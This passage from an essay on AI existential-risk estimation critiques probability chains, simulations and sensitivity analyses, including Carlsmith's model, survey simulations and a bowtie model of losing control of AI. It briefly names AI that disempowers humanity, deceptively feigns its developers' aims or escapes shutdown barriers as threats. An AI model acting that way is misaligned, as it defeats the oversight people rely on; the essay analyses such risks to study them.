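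Carlsmith accepts that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have raised his estimate, lower ones have to reduce it. The size of the reduction depends on how surprising the lower numbers are. Suppose someone who puts the risk at 10% thinks there is an 80% chance that the superforecasters will come out lower. If higher numbers would raise the estimate to 18%, lower numbers should reduce it to 8%, because 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 18% = 10%. Carlsmith hadn't written down a forecast in advance, but he thinks he would have expected lower numbers, which justifies only a small change.

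His complaint about the arguments is less persuasive, as he recognizes. Most of the considerations were already familiar, and much of the disagreement is about how to weigh them, which is hard to argue about on paper. He says this weighing may be where successful forecasters have the greatest advantage. His objection to the catastrophe link, which he regards as largely a question of ethics, is stronger. A good record of predicting elections and exchange rates doesn't give someone special authority on whether a future run by AI systems would be bad. But setting that link back to 95% would raise the product of the May medians only from 0.2% to 0.5%, so most of the disagreement would remain.

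Carlsmith also cited the 2022 tournament as a sign that superforecasters reach lower numbers even after engaging with the arguments in some depth. One participant replied that most superforecasters there had not done so, and that their own subgroup barely argued. Another participant, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected anchoring. The question documents mentioned Ord's 10% and one of Carlsmith's figures, and this participant thought that many people took those as the alarmist position and didn't want to go above it. These are two people's impressions of a different project, but Carlsmith's reviewers may have been anchored too, since they had all just read his 5% estimate.

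Some of the disagreement may be about when a catastrophe would happen. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a spring 2023 follow-up to the tournament, reports forecasts from eleven AI sceptics, mainly superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI risk. The sceptics' median for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. Over the next thousand years, and for a broader set of bad outcomes that included large falls in population and very low well-being, the medians were 30% and 40%. Each of Carlsmith's steps has to happen by 2070, so a superforecaster could give disempowerment a 5% chance by then and still think it considerably more likely in the long run.

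## Simulation and sensitivity analysis of risk models

Comparing people's answers can't reveal a bias they all share, so risk analysts in engineering and health economics start from the inputs. They state how wrong each input could be and calculate how uncertain that makes the result, a method called uncertainty propagation. They then use sensitivity analysis to measure how much of that uncertainty comes from each input. The same methods can rank biases, if someone is willing to estimate the size of each one.

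### Drawing the inputs at random

Monte Carlo simulation replaces each single number in a model with a probability distribution, which describes how likely each possible value is. A computer draws one value from each distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The average of the results estimates the mean, and the middle 90% of them form a 90% range.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) illustrates the method by estimating the yearly chance that the United States or Russia launches missiles because it mistakes a false alarm for an attack. Its fault tree multiplies where several things must all happen and adds where any one would be enough. For example, an ordinary false alarm in calm times leads to war only if officers pass it up to the country's leaders and the leaders decide to launch.

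Some inputs came from records, such as the number of false alarms in American warning systems each year from 1977 to 1983. Others were judgements. The yearly chance of a crisis between the two countries ranged from 0 to 6%, with 2% most likely, which corresponds to one Cuban Missile Crisis in fifty years. For events that had never happened in n opportunities, such as a launch after a serious false alarm, they used the distribution

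f(p) = (n + 1) × (1 − p)ⁿ

which treats every value of p as equally likely at the start and then takes the clean record into account. Its average is 1/(n + 2). Ten alarms without a launch would therefore give an average of 1 in 12 for the next one, so a short record leaves the estimate high.

They ran the model 10,000 times under each of two assumptions about calm periods.

| Could leaders believe a false alarm in calm times? | Mean chance per year | Median | 90% range |
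|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| No | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The top row's range covers a factor of 350 but doesn't include the possibility that the assumption behind it is wrong. Changing that one assumption halves the mean and cuts the median by two-thirds. More runs would not have revealed this, because a simulation varies only what its author has made variable. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values. They say some of their inputs are probably too high, while the failures they left out would make the total too low. History can't settle the matter either, because a steady 2% annual risk would still leave a 45% chance of forty years without such a war.

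The model is more useful for comparing policies. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to check an alarm. This policy lowers the median by two-thirds under the first assumption and by nine-tenths under the second, so it helps in both cases, although the size of the benefit is uncertain.

To find the most important inputs, they ranked the 10,000 draws of each input from lowest to highest and measured how closely that order matched the order of the results. An input matters by this measure only if it is uncertain and the result depends on it. The time available for a decision and the chance that leaders would launch scored near the top. The chance of nuclear terrorism scored low, although estimates of it ranged from almost nothing to near certainty over ten years. Terrorism causes so few of the model's false alarms that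 even a large error in that estimate barely changes the total.

### Ways of ranking inputs

The simplest ranking method is one-at-a-time analysis. The analyst sets one input to its low value and then its high value, keeps the other inputs at their central values, and records the two results. A bar chart of the results, with the widest bar at the top, is called a tornado diagram because it looks like a funnel.

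In Carlsmith's chain, lowering alignment difficulty alone by half a unit of log-odds gives a total of 3.7%, and raising it by the same amount gives 6.7%. The disempowerment link gives the same totals because it is also at 40%. The catastrophe link moves the total only between 5.0% and 5.2%. Moving all six links together by up to half a unit gives totals from 1.5% to 13%. A tornado diagram with one bar per link doesn't show this range, so someone looking at its six short bars could conclude that the estimate is fairly solid.

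Even when errors are independent, changing one input at a time can greatly understate the range of possible totals. Suppose an estimate multiplies the probabilities of two links, each independently equally likely to be 10% or 90%. Holding one link at its average of 50% and changing the other gives totals of 5% and 45%. Changing both gives 1%, 9% (in two ways) and 81%. The effect of each link depends on the value of the other, which statisticians call an interaction.

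Global methods vary everything at once. The best known are Sobol indices, which divide up the variance of the result. If Y is the result and Xᵢ an input, the main effect of that input is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

The numerator measures how much the average of Y, taken over all the other inputs, varies as Xᵢ changes. The total effect also counts every interaction that involves Xᵢ.

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

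The total effect of Xᵢ is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if we learned everything except Xᵢ. In the two-link example, the overall probability averages 5% when the first link is 10% and 45% when it is 90%. That gives a main effect of 38% for each link. The interaction accounts for the remaining 24%, so each link has a total effect of 62%.

The two totals add up to 124%, because they count the interaction twice. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) describes this as a difficulty with the older indices, since main effects can sum to less than the whole variance and total effects to more. Shapley attribution fixes the sum. It comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Imagine learning the inputs one by one, and credit each with the extra variance it explains when its turn comes. An input's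 Shapley share is its average credit over every possible order. With n inputs, and v(u) for the share of variance that a group of inputs u explains, the formula is

Shᵢ = (1/n) × Σ [v(u with i) − v(u)] / (number of groups of the same size as u)

where the sum and the count cover all groups that leave out input i. In the example, each link earns 38% if we learn it first and 62% if we learn it second, so each gets 50%.

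Borgonovo's delta drops variance altogether. It measures how far learning an input changes the whole distribution of the result.

δᵢ = ½ × E[ ∫ |f(y) − f(y | xᵢ)| dy ]

Here f(y) is the distribution of the result before we learn the input, f(y | xᵢ) is the distribution afterwards, and the average is over the input's possible values. A delta of 0 means the input makes no difference, and 1 is the maximum. In the two-link chain, the totals of 1%, 9% and 81% initially have probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. If we learn that the first link is 10%, a total of 81% becomes impossible and its 25% probability moves to the total of 1%. A quarter of the probability has moved, so delta is 0.25.

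| Method | What it misses |
|---|---|
| One at a time | Interactions, and errors that move several inputs together |
| Sobol indices | Features of the result that variance doesn't capture; hard to interpret if inputs are correlated |
| Shapley shares | Whether an input earns its credit through interaction or through correlation |
| Borgonovo's delta | The direction of the effect, and which inputs interact |

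The choice of sensitivity measure can change how a model's inputs rank. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) applied several methods to one model of how metals behave under stress. One of the model's ten inputs explained about 70% of the variance by itself, and another came second with about 10%. Under the delta measure, a different input came second and the first input's lead was smaller.

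The Sobol indices also depend on the scale of the result. Taking the logarithm changes them but, as Francom and Nachtsheim point out, leaves delta unchanged. This is convenient for a chain because the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the interaction disappears and each link in the example has a main effect of exactly 50%. The drawback, as with the superforecasters' totals, is that differences between tiny risks count for as much as differences between large ones.

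Correlated inputs cause the most serious problems, and they are normal when one person estimates every link in a chain. Shapley shares still add up to 100%, but *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) notes that they can't separate interaction from dependence. In the extreme case where two inputs always move together and the model uses only the first, the second still gets half the credit, because knowing either one is enough to know the result. If one person's general pessimism affected all six links in a chain, the method would divide its effect among the links without identifying pessimism as the common cause.

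### Ranking biases instead of links

The remedy is to make the bias itself an input. In Carlsmith's chain, let S be a shift in log-odds that affects all six links, eᵢ an error in link i alone, and R the effect on ln P of routes to catastrophe that the chain leaves out. Using the 1 − p weights from before, and writing wᵢ for the weight of link i, the logarithm of the total is roughly

ln P ≈ ln(5.1%) + 2.15 × S + Σ wᵢ × eᵢ + R

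We assign standard deviations of 0.5 to the shared shift, 0.5 to each link's own error and 0.3 to missing routes. The last figure fits Carlsmith's remark that he would add a percentage point or two for other routes, which would raise ln P by about 0.2 to 0.3. If all these errors are independent, their variances add.

| Source of error | Calculation | Variance in ln P | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared shift | 2.15² × 0.5² | 1.156 | 77% |
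| Errors in single links | (0.35² + 0.20² + 0.60² + 0.35² + 0.60² + 0.05²) × 0.5² | 0.252 | 17% |
| Missing routes | 0.3² | 0.090 | 6% |
| **Total** | | **1.498** | **100%** |

The shared shift contributes most of the variance, although its spread is no larger than that of a single link's error. Its contribution scales with the square of the summed weights (4.62), while the combined contribution of the separate errors scales with the sum of the squared weights (1.01). Because the inputs are independent and the formula only adds them, the Sobol main effect, Sobol total effect and Shapley share would be equal for each input.

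These first-order figures treat the weights as fixed. This approximation is easy to check for the shared shift, because the total always rises with it. The shift's 90% range of −0.82 to +0.82 puts Carlsmith's total between 0.6% and 21% when calculated exactly, compared with 0.9% to 30% under the approximation.

The ranking depends on the assumed spreads, which nobody has measured for estimates like this one. These are the shares for some other spreads.

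| Spread of shared shift | Spread of link errors | Spread of missing routes | Shared shift | Link errors | Missing routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 77% | 17% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 51% | 45% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 46% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.13 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 19% | 60% | 21% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 28% | 24% | 48% |

The shared shift contributes more than the link errors whenever its spread is more than 47% of theirs. The fourth row is arguably realistic, because any two links' errors there have a correlation of about 0.06, as Cooke found for one expert's answers to different questions. In that row, the link errors contribute more than the shared shift. Individual links are therefore the main concern if Cooke's figure applies to extinction, though readers who doubt that it does have reason to prefer the top row.

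Missing routes rank first in the last row. A spread of 0.7 means the allowance for them could typically be wrong by a factor of two. A bell curve is a poor fit for this input because an omitted route can only add risk. Anyone building such a model should raise the central estimate for missing routes as well as widen the range.

Variance also doesn't capture a bias whose size is already known. If we knew that all six of Carlsmith's figures were half a unit too high, the correct total would be 1.5%, but the shared shift would account for none of the variance because it would have no spread. The table ranks what remains uncertain, so it is a good guide to what to investigate next but not to how far the published 5% is from the truth.

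### Five thousand imaginary respondents

Published models of AI risk have mostly varied the inputs without modeling biases. In 2022 a health economist entered an essay contest run by the FTX Future Fund with a simulation based on Carlsmith's premises. The contest asked how likely a catastrophe from out-of-control AI would be if artificial general intelligence were invented, so the economist dropped Carlsmith's 2070 deadline and added a question to separate AI that escapes control from AI that somebody deliberately uses to kill. Forty-two readers of three online forums where AI risk is a common subject gave a probability for each step.

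The simulation used a technique from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The paradox is that the universe seems to have room for many civilisations, but we see none. The usual calculation multiplies single best guesses for a chain of factors, such as how often life begins on a suitable planet. Sandberg and colleagues replaced the guesses with realistic ranges and found a substantial chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The economist likewise picked one respondent's answer at random for the first step, another's for the second and so on, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times.

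About half of the 5,000 results were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. The economist's headline figure of 1.6% is the average of the results' log-odds, converted back to a probability. Multiplying the group's typical answers to each question instead gave 18.7%. The explanation offered was that high and low answers don't cancel out when multiplied. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1%, and a final answer of 100% can't raise that product.

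That explanation is correct about the typical result but not about the average one. The mean of the 5,000 results was 9.65%, and multiplying the mean answers to each question gives almost the same figure, 9.74%, as a reader predicted. When the draws are independent, the mean of a product equals the product of the means, so the simulation had no effect on the mean. The drop from 18.7% to 1.6% came from averaging log-odds instead of taking ordinary means at two stages. The 18.7% was calculated from the typical answer to each question, found by averaging log-odds, whereas ordinary means would give 9.7%. The 1.6% was then found by averaging the log-odds of the skewed results.

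Readers of the essay argued at length about that second choice. One of them proposed a game in which you win $80 if two coins both land heads and lose $20 otherwise. The first coin is fair. The second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and you don't know which. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%. The mean is 25%, and at that chance you would gain $5 per game on average. Averaging the log-odds gives 9%, and at that chance you would lose money on average. Anyone who played many times, with a new second coin each time, would win about a quarter of the games and make money.

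The mean is right for this purpose because a risk chain produces a probability. If several possibilities each imply a different chance of catastrophe, the overall chance is the average of those chances, weighted by how likely each possibility is. The comparison with aliens fails here because the average in that case is a number of civilisations, while the question is how likely it is that there are none. If a coin toss decided whether the universe would contain ten billion civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but an empty sky would be no surprise because its probability would be 50%.

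Averaging log-odds is better suited to combining forecasts from several people who have all considered the same question. Another reader, who works on forecasting, cited two large comparisons in which that method beat the ordinary mean. The 5,000 results here are combinations of answers that no single person gave, so this defence is weaker than it would be if each result were one person's forecast.

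The economist thought the shape of the distribution mattered more than the argument over averages. Suppose houses in your area have an average fire risk of 10% a year because a bad electrician wired some of them. Your own house has a risk of either 1% or 50%, and finding out who wired it is far more useful than taking precautions suited to 10%. Similarly, a funder might pay for research into whether AI risk is high or low before paying for protection. This is reasonable if research could find the answer. The spread of answers in a survey doesn't show that it could, because people can disagree even when none of them knows anything the others could learn.

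### Mixing one person's answers with another's

A more damaging objection is to how the simulation mixed people's answers. A reader imagined two respondents, Aida and Bjorn. Aida gives 10% for each of six steps, so her overall estimate is one in a million. Bjorn gives 99% for each, so his is 94%. Someone who trusts them equally should put the risk at 47%. But if the simulation picks one of their answers at random for each step, the mean falls to 2.6%. The typical mixture takes three answers from each and comes to 0.1%, which is far from what either of them believes.

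The reader suspected that real respondents differ in much the same way, with some more hopeful than others on every question. The economist replied that most of the correlations between answers were weak. A check on the survey partly supports both of them. Compared with keeping each person's six answers together, mixing answers from different people nearly halved the mean, from 17.3% to 9.7%, and lowered the average in log-odds from 2.3% to 1.6%. The comparison isn't exact, because some respondents skipped questions. For anyone who accepts the survey and wants a probability to act on, the appropriate figure is near 17%, not 1.6%.

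The survey's respondents were volunteers from communities already worried about AI, which is a reason to doubt its results. A few very low answers also greatly reduced the headline figure. Removing the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each question raised it from 1.6% to about 7%.

The simulation also allowed a simple sensitivity analysis. The economist compared the answers behind runs with a total below 3% to those behind runs with a total above 35%. Apart from the new question about deliberate killing, disempowerment was the step that best separated the two sets of runs. Respondents disagreed about this step, with self-described experts putting the chance that humanity would fail to contain a misbehaving system at three in four and the others putting it at about even. It also accounted for a large share of the disagreement among the superforecasters.

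The economist left doubts about the list of steps to a second study, and hoped that the Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project would address them properly. MTAIR arranges the considerations in a branching network, multiplying probabilities where every event must happen and adding them where there are alternative routes. It can therefore include some routes that a single chain leaves out. However, a network has more places for a shared bias to enter, and every branch needs its own estimates.

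### A range that is too narrow

A preprint from June 2026 also uses several routes. It estimates the chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070 with a bowtie diagram, a tool from industrial safety that puts threats on the left, the accident in the middle and consequences on the right. There are six threats, including AI that improves itself, AI that pretends to share its developers' aims, and misuse by people. Each has two or three barriers in its way, such as safety audits or a means of shutting the system down. The chance of losing control along one route is

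(chance of the threat) × (chance that barrier 1 fails) × (chance that barrier 2 fails) × …

and the model adds up the six routes. Self-improving AI, for example, has a 15% chance of arising and faces three barriers with failure rates of 60%, 40% and 45%, which multiply to 1.6%. After 1,000 random runs, the median for all six routes together was 12.8%, with a 90% range of 11.3% to 14.4%.

That is a very narrow range for a question on which experts' answers differ by factors of a hundred or more. The preprint interprets it as a sign of consistency, but a better explanation is that the model draws every input independently. With 23 inputs on the left-hand side, a low value for one nearly always offsets a high value for another, and adding six routes narrows the range further. More runs would not change this, because with 1,000 runs the random error in the mean is already only about 0.03 percentage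 points.

The problem is visible in the preprint's own sensitivity analysis. Setting all six threats to their lowest values gives 8.2%, and setting them to their highest gives 17.9%, both well outside the 90% range. The comparison is slightly unfair because these are extremes, but the published inputs allow a fairer one.

| What moves together | 90% range for losing control |
|---|---|
| Nothing (published result) | 11.3% to 14.4% |
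| The six threats, with barriers fixed | 9.6% to 16.4% |
| All threats and barriers | 6.4% to 23.5% |

The last two rows set every varying input to its 5th percentile and then to its 95th. Nobody's errors are perfectly correlated, so the bottom row is an upper limit for errors in the same direction. But independence is hard to defend even within the model. It uses the same barrier, techniques for keeping AI aligned as it grows more capable, against three different threats, with the same 45% failure rate each time. That creates the state-of-knowledge correlation familiar from the nuclear industry, which the model omits.

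The inputs share another source of error. Several come from Carlsmith's report, Ord's book and one survey of AI researchers, often by a loose inference from a figure about something else. The preprint presents the agreement between its result and experts' estimates as reassuring, but a model built from experts' estimates would probably agree with them anyway.

In the tornado diagram, the threats rank first, with a change of nearly 40% either way. The barriers follow, with alignment techniques at about 10% and shutdown mechanisms and international rules at 5% to 6%. This ranking partly reflects how the analysis grouped the inputs. The threats bar varies six inputs at once, including at least one in every route, while the other bars vary one to three each. Comparing the barriers with each other is therefore a better guide to spending than comparing them with the threats.

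### Sampling one expert at a time

Keeping each expert's answers together avoids the mixing problem. Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, did this in nine models of how AI could increase the harm from cyber-attacks, described in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). Each model calculates an expected yearly loss in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.

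In each run, the computer picks one expert and draws all the factors from that person's ranges. With Aida and Bjorn, about half of the runs would be near one in a million and half near 94%, giving the correct mean of 47%. The method preserves the differences between experts, but it can't reveal an error they all make. It also doesn't capture an expert's doubt about their own general outlook, if that doubt should move all their answers together.

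The experts gave best guesses and plausible ranges under the IDEA procedure. An expert who is far from the group should usually give wider ranges, so the researchers compared the width of each expert's ranges with their distance from the average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts and averaged 0.38. Some experts' ranges were evidently a poor guide to how much others disagreed with them, and a simulation uses those ranges without correcting them.

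To find what drives the extra harm from AI, Murray and colleagues used Shapley attribution on the logarithm of the loss. Because the factors multiply, each one's contribution reduces to

ln(value with AI / value without AI)

For instance, if AI made attackers 1.5 times as numerous and doubled their chance of success, the contributions would be 0.41 and 0.69, or 37% and 63% of the increase. No factor dominated across the nine models. The number of attempts was never the largest contributor, but the order otherwise varied between models, and some factors fell. The researchers also calculated Borgonovo's delta, which measures each factor's contribution to the uncertainty in the loss rather than to the increase. No single factor explained most of the uncertainty, and all four contributed similar amounts.

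This is consistent with the 77% for a shared shift in Carlsmith's chain, because the four factors correspond to links and these models have no input for a bias that affects all of them. If a common outlook were affecting every factor, one might find that they all matter about equally.

Human experts are slow and expensive, so nine of them worked on only one of the nine models. For the rest, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five experts with different backgrounds. On the model both groups judged, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were often lower than the humans', by up to 70%.

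Such gaps compound when quantities are multiplied. If all three quantities in a model were 70% too low, their product would be too low by a factor of 37. The humans did expect a much larger increase in total harm than the simulated experts, in some cases more than ten times as large. The humans' distributions also had fatter tails, which grew fatter as they considered more capable AI, whereas the simulated experts' tails followed no clear pattern.

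No one knows the true values, so the humans could be the ones who are wrong. But the simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, and because one model simulated all five, they are likely to share its biases. Sampling from one simulated expert at a time preserves the small differences between them but doesn't correct any error they share. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. AI has also become much better at cyber-attacks since late 2025, so their figures for the best AI of that time are out of date.

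## Errors in the model itself and in which estimates get noticed

A simulation can vary every number in a model and still miss a mistake in the model's structure, such as a wrong step in a chain. A separate error arises after people have made their estimates, because the most alarming figures attract the most attention and are also the most likely to be too high.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

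A calculation of risk gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, build this into a formula. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report gives a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw. If the risk would be 1% in that case, the possibility of a flaw adds 1 in 100,000 to the total risk, making it about 10,000 times the report's figure. The total would hardly change if the report's estimate were one in a trillion.

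| Figure from the argument | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5% | 30% | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| 5% | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| 5% | 30% | 20% | 9.5% |

Allowing for a flaw in the model raises a tiny estimate, such as one in a billion, because almost any plausible risk is higher than that. It can move a moderate estimate either way. If there is a 30% chance that Carlsmith's chain is unsound, his 5% estimate can't fall below 3.5% (70% of 5%), even if the risk would be zero in that case. General doubt about a moderate estimate is therefore a poor reason to dismiss it.

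The formula also limits how low a chain can credibly go. The lowest product among the superforecasters was about 1 in 57 million. If that person allowed a 1% chance that the six premises misdescribe the problem, and a 1% risk in that case, their total would be about 1 in 10,000. With the same allowance, the forecaster whose links multiplied to 1 in 450,000 would reach almost the same total, even though the two original products differ by a factor of more than 100.

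If the argument is flawed, a reasonable starting estimate of the risk is the probability one would have given without the argument. Ord and colleagues reason similarly in answering the objection that their method would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of a way that dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to destroy it, and the two risks cancel.

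### How often arguments fail

No one has measured how often risk assessments contain a serious mistake, so Ord and colleagues looked at comparable failures. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. One statistical model suggests the retraction rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher, although physics may be more reliable than medicine.

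Simple slips are common too. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on getting it right. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying errors. Few of those errors would overturn a conclusion, so the chance of a serious flaw is lower than 11%.

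An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another used metric ones.

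If T, M and C mean that the theory, the model and the calculation are good enough for the purpose, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

Anyone can check Carlsmith's multiplication in a minute, so nearly all the doubt about his argument concerns the theory and the model. Giving those 95% and 75%, for example, would make the whole argument 71% likely to be sound, close to the 70% in the table. (This is another chain, so people can make all the usual mistakes when they fill it in.)

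### Two particle colliders

Ord and colleagues tested their formula on fears that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. One was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States would create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more strange matter on contact. An influential safety analysis put the chance below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis needed about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error, far larger than the risk the analysis estimated.

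The argument turned out to have a gap. It relied on the survival of the Earth and other bodies under natural bombardment by cosmic rays. But nobody would be left to observe a place that had been destroyed, so our own survival is weaker evidence than it seems. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005. Their corrected analysis put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year, lower than the original limit. A flaw in a safety argument therefore doesn't necessarily mean the danger is greater, which is some reason to assign a fairly low probability to disaster even if the argument is flawed.

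The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider was that it might create dangerous black holes. Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people alive, this allows a probability of about 1.5 in 10 million for a disaster that killed everyone. If the chance of a serious flaw in the safety report was 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given such a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it would be overly bold to assume this without further argument, and concluded that the report shouldn't be the last word. The collider has since run for years without harm, but this is weak evidence for either side, because both would have thought it very likely.

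They praised the report for giving three arguments in sequence. Black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. If both arguments failed, the black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would long ago have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

If three arguments each have a 1% chance of failing and their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 1,000,000. But all three depend on modern physics, so their failures may be correlated, as with the nuclear engineers' pair of valves. If the failure of the first raised the second's chance of failing to 20%, and the failure of both raised the third's to 50%, the chance that all three fail would be 1 in 1,000.

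### Overconfidence in physics

Physicists can repeat their measurements, and rivals check them, but the margins of error they publish are still too narrow. A 98% range should miss the accepted value 2% of the time. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (2002, first published in 1986), Henrion and Fischhoff report that 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties missed. In seven other sets of measurements, the share of misses ran from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

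Some of these errors came from the experimenters' unquestioned assumptions. Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge was off by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, because he used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. Repeating the experiment with that value would have made the result more precise without correcting the error.

Agreement among measurements did not guarantee accuracy either. Six measurements of one quantity in particle physics agreed reasonably well before 1973, but later, more accurate measurements differed from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations. Measurements of the speed of light between 1935 and 1941 converged on a value 17 kilometres per second below today's accepted value.

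Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, took 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and compared results for the same quantity in pairs. If the stated uncertainties were right and the errors followed a bell curve, fewer than one pair in a million would differ by more than five times their combined uncertainty. The actual share was 7.8% for physical constants and 2% in medicine.

Selective publication can't be the main explanation for this pattern, though it could contribute if journals preferred surprising results. Bailey found the worst share, 12%, in tests where many laboratories measured the same thing without knowing the expected answer or one another's results. The record doesn't show whether extinction estimates are too high or too low, but it suggests that the ranges around them are too narrow, since the people making them have no measurements to repeat.

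### Adding time to the six steps

The health economist who simulated 5,000 respondents tested the structure of Carlsmith's chain in a second essay. The chain covers whether AI gets through every step on the way to catastrophe, but the economist objects that AI also has to do so before something else stops it. If people first find a complete solution to the alignment problem, or some other disaster ends civilisation, the later steps can't happen.

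The economist therefore restructured the chain so that the result depended on which of three events came first: an AI catastrophe, a solution to alignment, or an unrelated disaster. The economist fixed the probability of each step at its average from a survey of people interested in AI risk. Only the dates varied, drawn at random from the same survey, so that any change in the result would come from the new structure. The estimated risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

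The typical answers were 2054 to 2057 for catastrophe and 2060 for a solution, so in a model that used only those dates, the solution would arrive slightly too late. But about 20% of respondents expected the solution first, and modeling the two events as a race gives their answers some weight. Some of the probability removed from AI catastrophe moved to other disasters, so humanity's overall prospects improved by less than the AI figure suggests.

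A fall of about a third is large for one assumption, but a shared shift of only 0.18 units of log-odds would have the same effect on Carlsmith's chain. Part of the fall may also be double counting. Someone who gives alignment difficulty 40% may already have considered that researchers could solve the problem in time, and modelling a race against a solution would then subtract that possibility twice. The correction is also smaller if AI arrives early, as in recent forecasts that put very capable AI in 2027. In the model, moving AI's invention from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk.

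The economist modelled alignment as a single event that removes the risk completely. That assumption is hard to defend, and the economist said the new model was worse than Carlsmith's in several ways. The result is better evidence that a model's structure affects its estimate than that 6.7% is right.

### The methods behind published figures

Beard and colleagues rated ten methods of estimating existential risk on four criteria. The ratings are their own informal judgements.

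| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Simple models, including chains | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Structured panels, such as Delphi | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |

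A Bayesian network is a diagram of events in which each event has a table of probabilities that depend on the events leading to it. It can represent connections that a simple chain leaves out, but at the time nobody had applied one directly to existential risk. Carlsmith's later report combines the first two rows, although it explains its reasoning far more fully than most of the individual opinions reviewed.

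No method did well on everything, and the easy ones were mostly weak. Beard and colleagues also found that researchers neglected improvements that take little effort. For instance, a few hours of training can make most people reasonably well calibrated about their own uncertainty, but few researchers who had published personal estimates mentioned such training.

They blame reputation for much of this. People who admit uncertainty seem less credible, and people who show their reasoning give critics something to attack. One estimate of the risk of nuclear war rests on evidence that was openly selected to avoid looking "alarmist". Audiences also seem readier to accept a single figure from a well-known person than a panel's judgement. All of this helps confident personal estimates get more attention than careful ones.

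Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, replied in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020) that an estimate means little without a threshold of severity. Most of the figures in the review were for events such as nuclear wars or eruptions, and didn't include the chance that the event would bring down civilisation. Carlsmith's last link is meant to supply that step for AI.

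Baum also argued that there are no shortcuts to good risk analysis, and that a number is worth producing only if a decision depends on it. If a precaution has no drawbacks, people should take it whatever the size of the risk. In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted that rigorous methods are harder to use but said the field could easily improve on both counts. The calibration training supports this claim, since it takes an afternoon, but it wouldn't show whether a chain has the right steps.

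### Why the top-ranked risk is probably overstated

Suppose ten risks are equally large, and someone estimates each with an independent random error whose standard deviation is one natural-log unit, or a factor of about 2.7. As a group, the estimates are not biased up or down, but the highest one is highest only because of its error. On average its logarithm is 1.54 units too high, so the estimate is typically about 4.7 (e^1.54) times too high.

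| Number of equal risks | Typical overstatement of the highest estimate |
|---|---|
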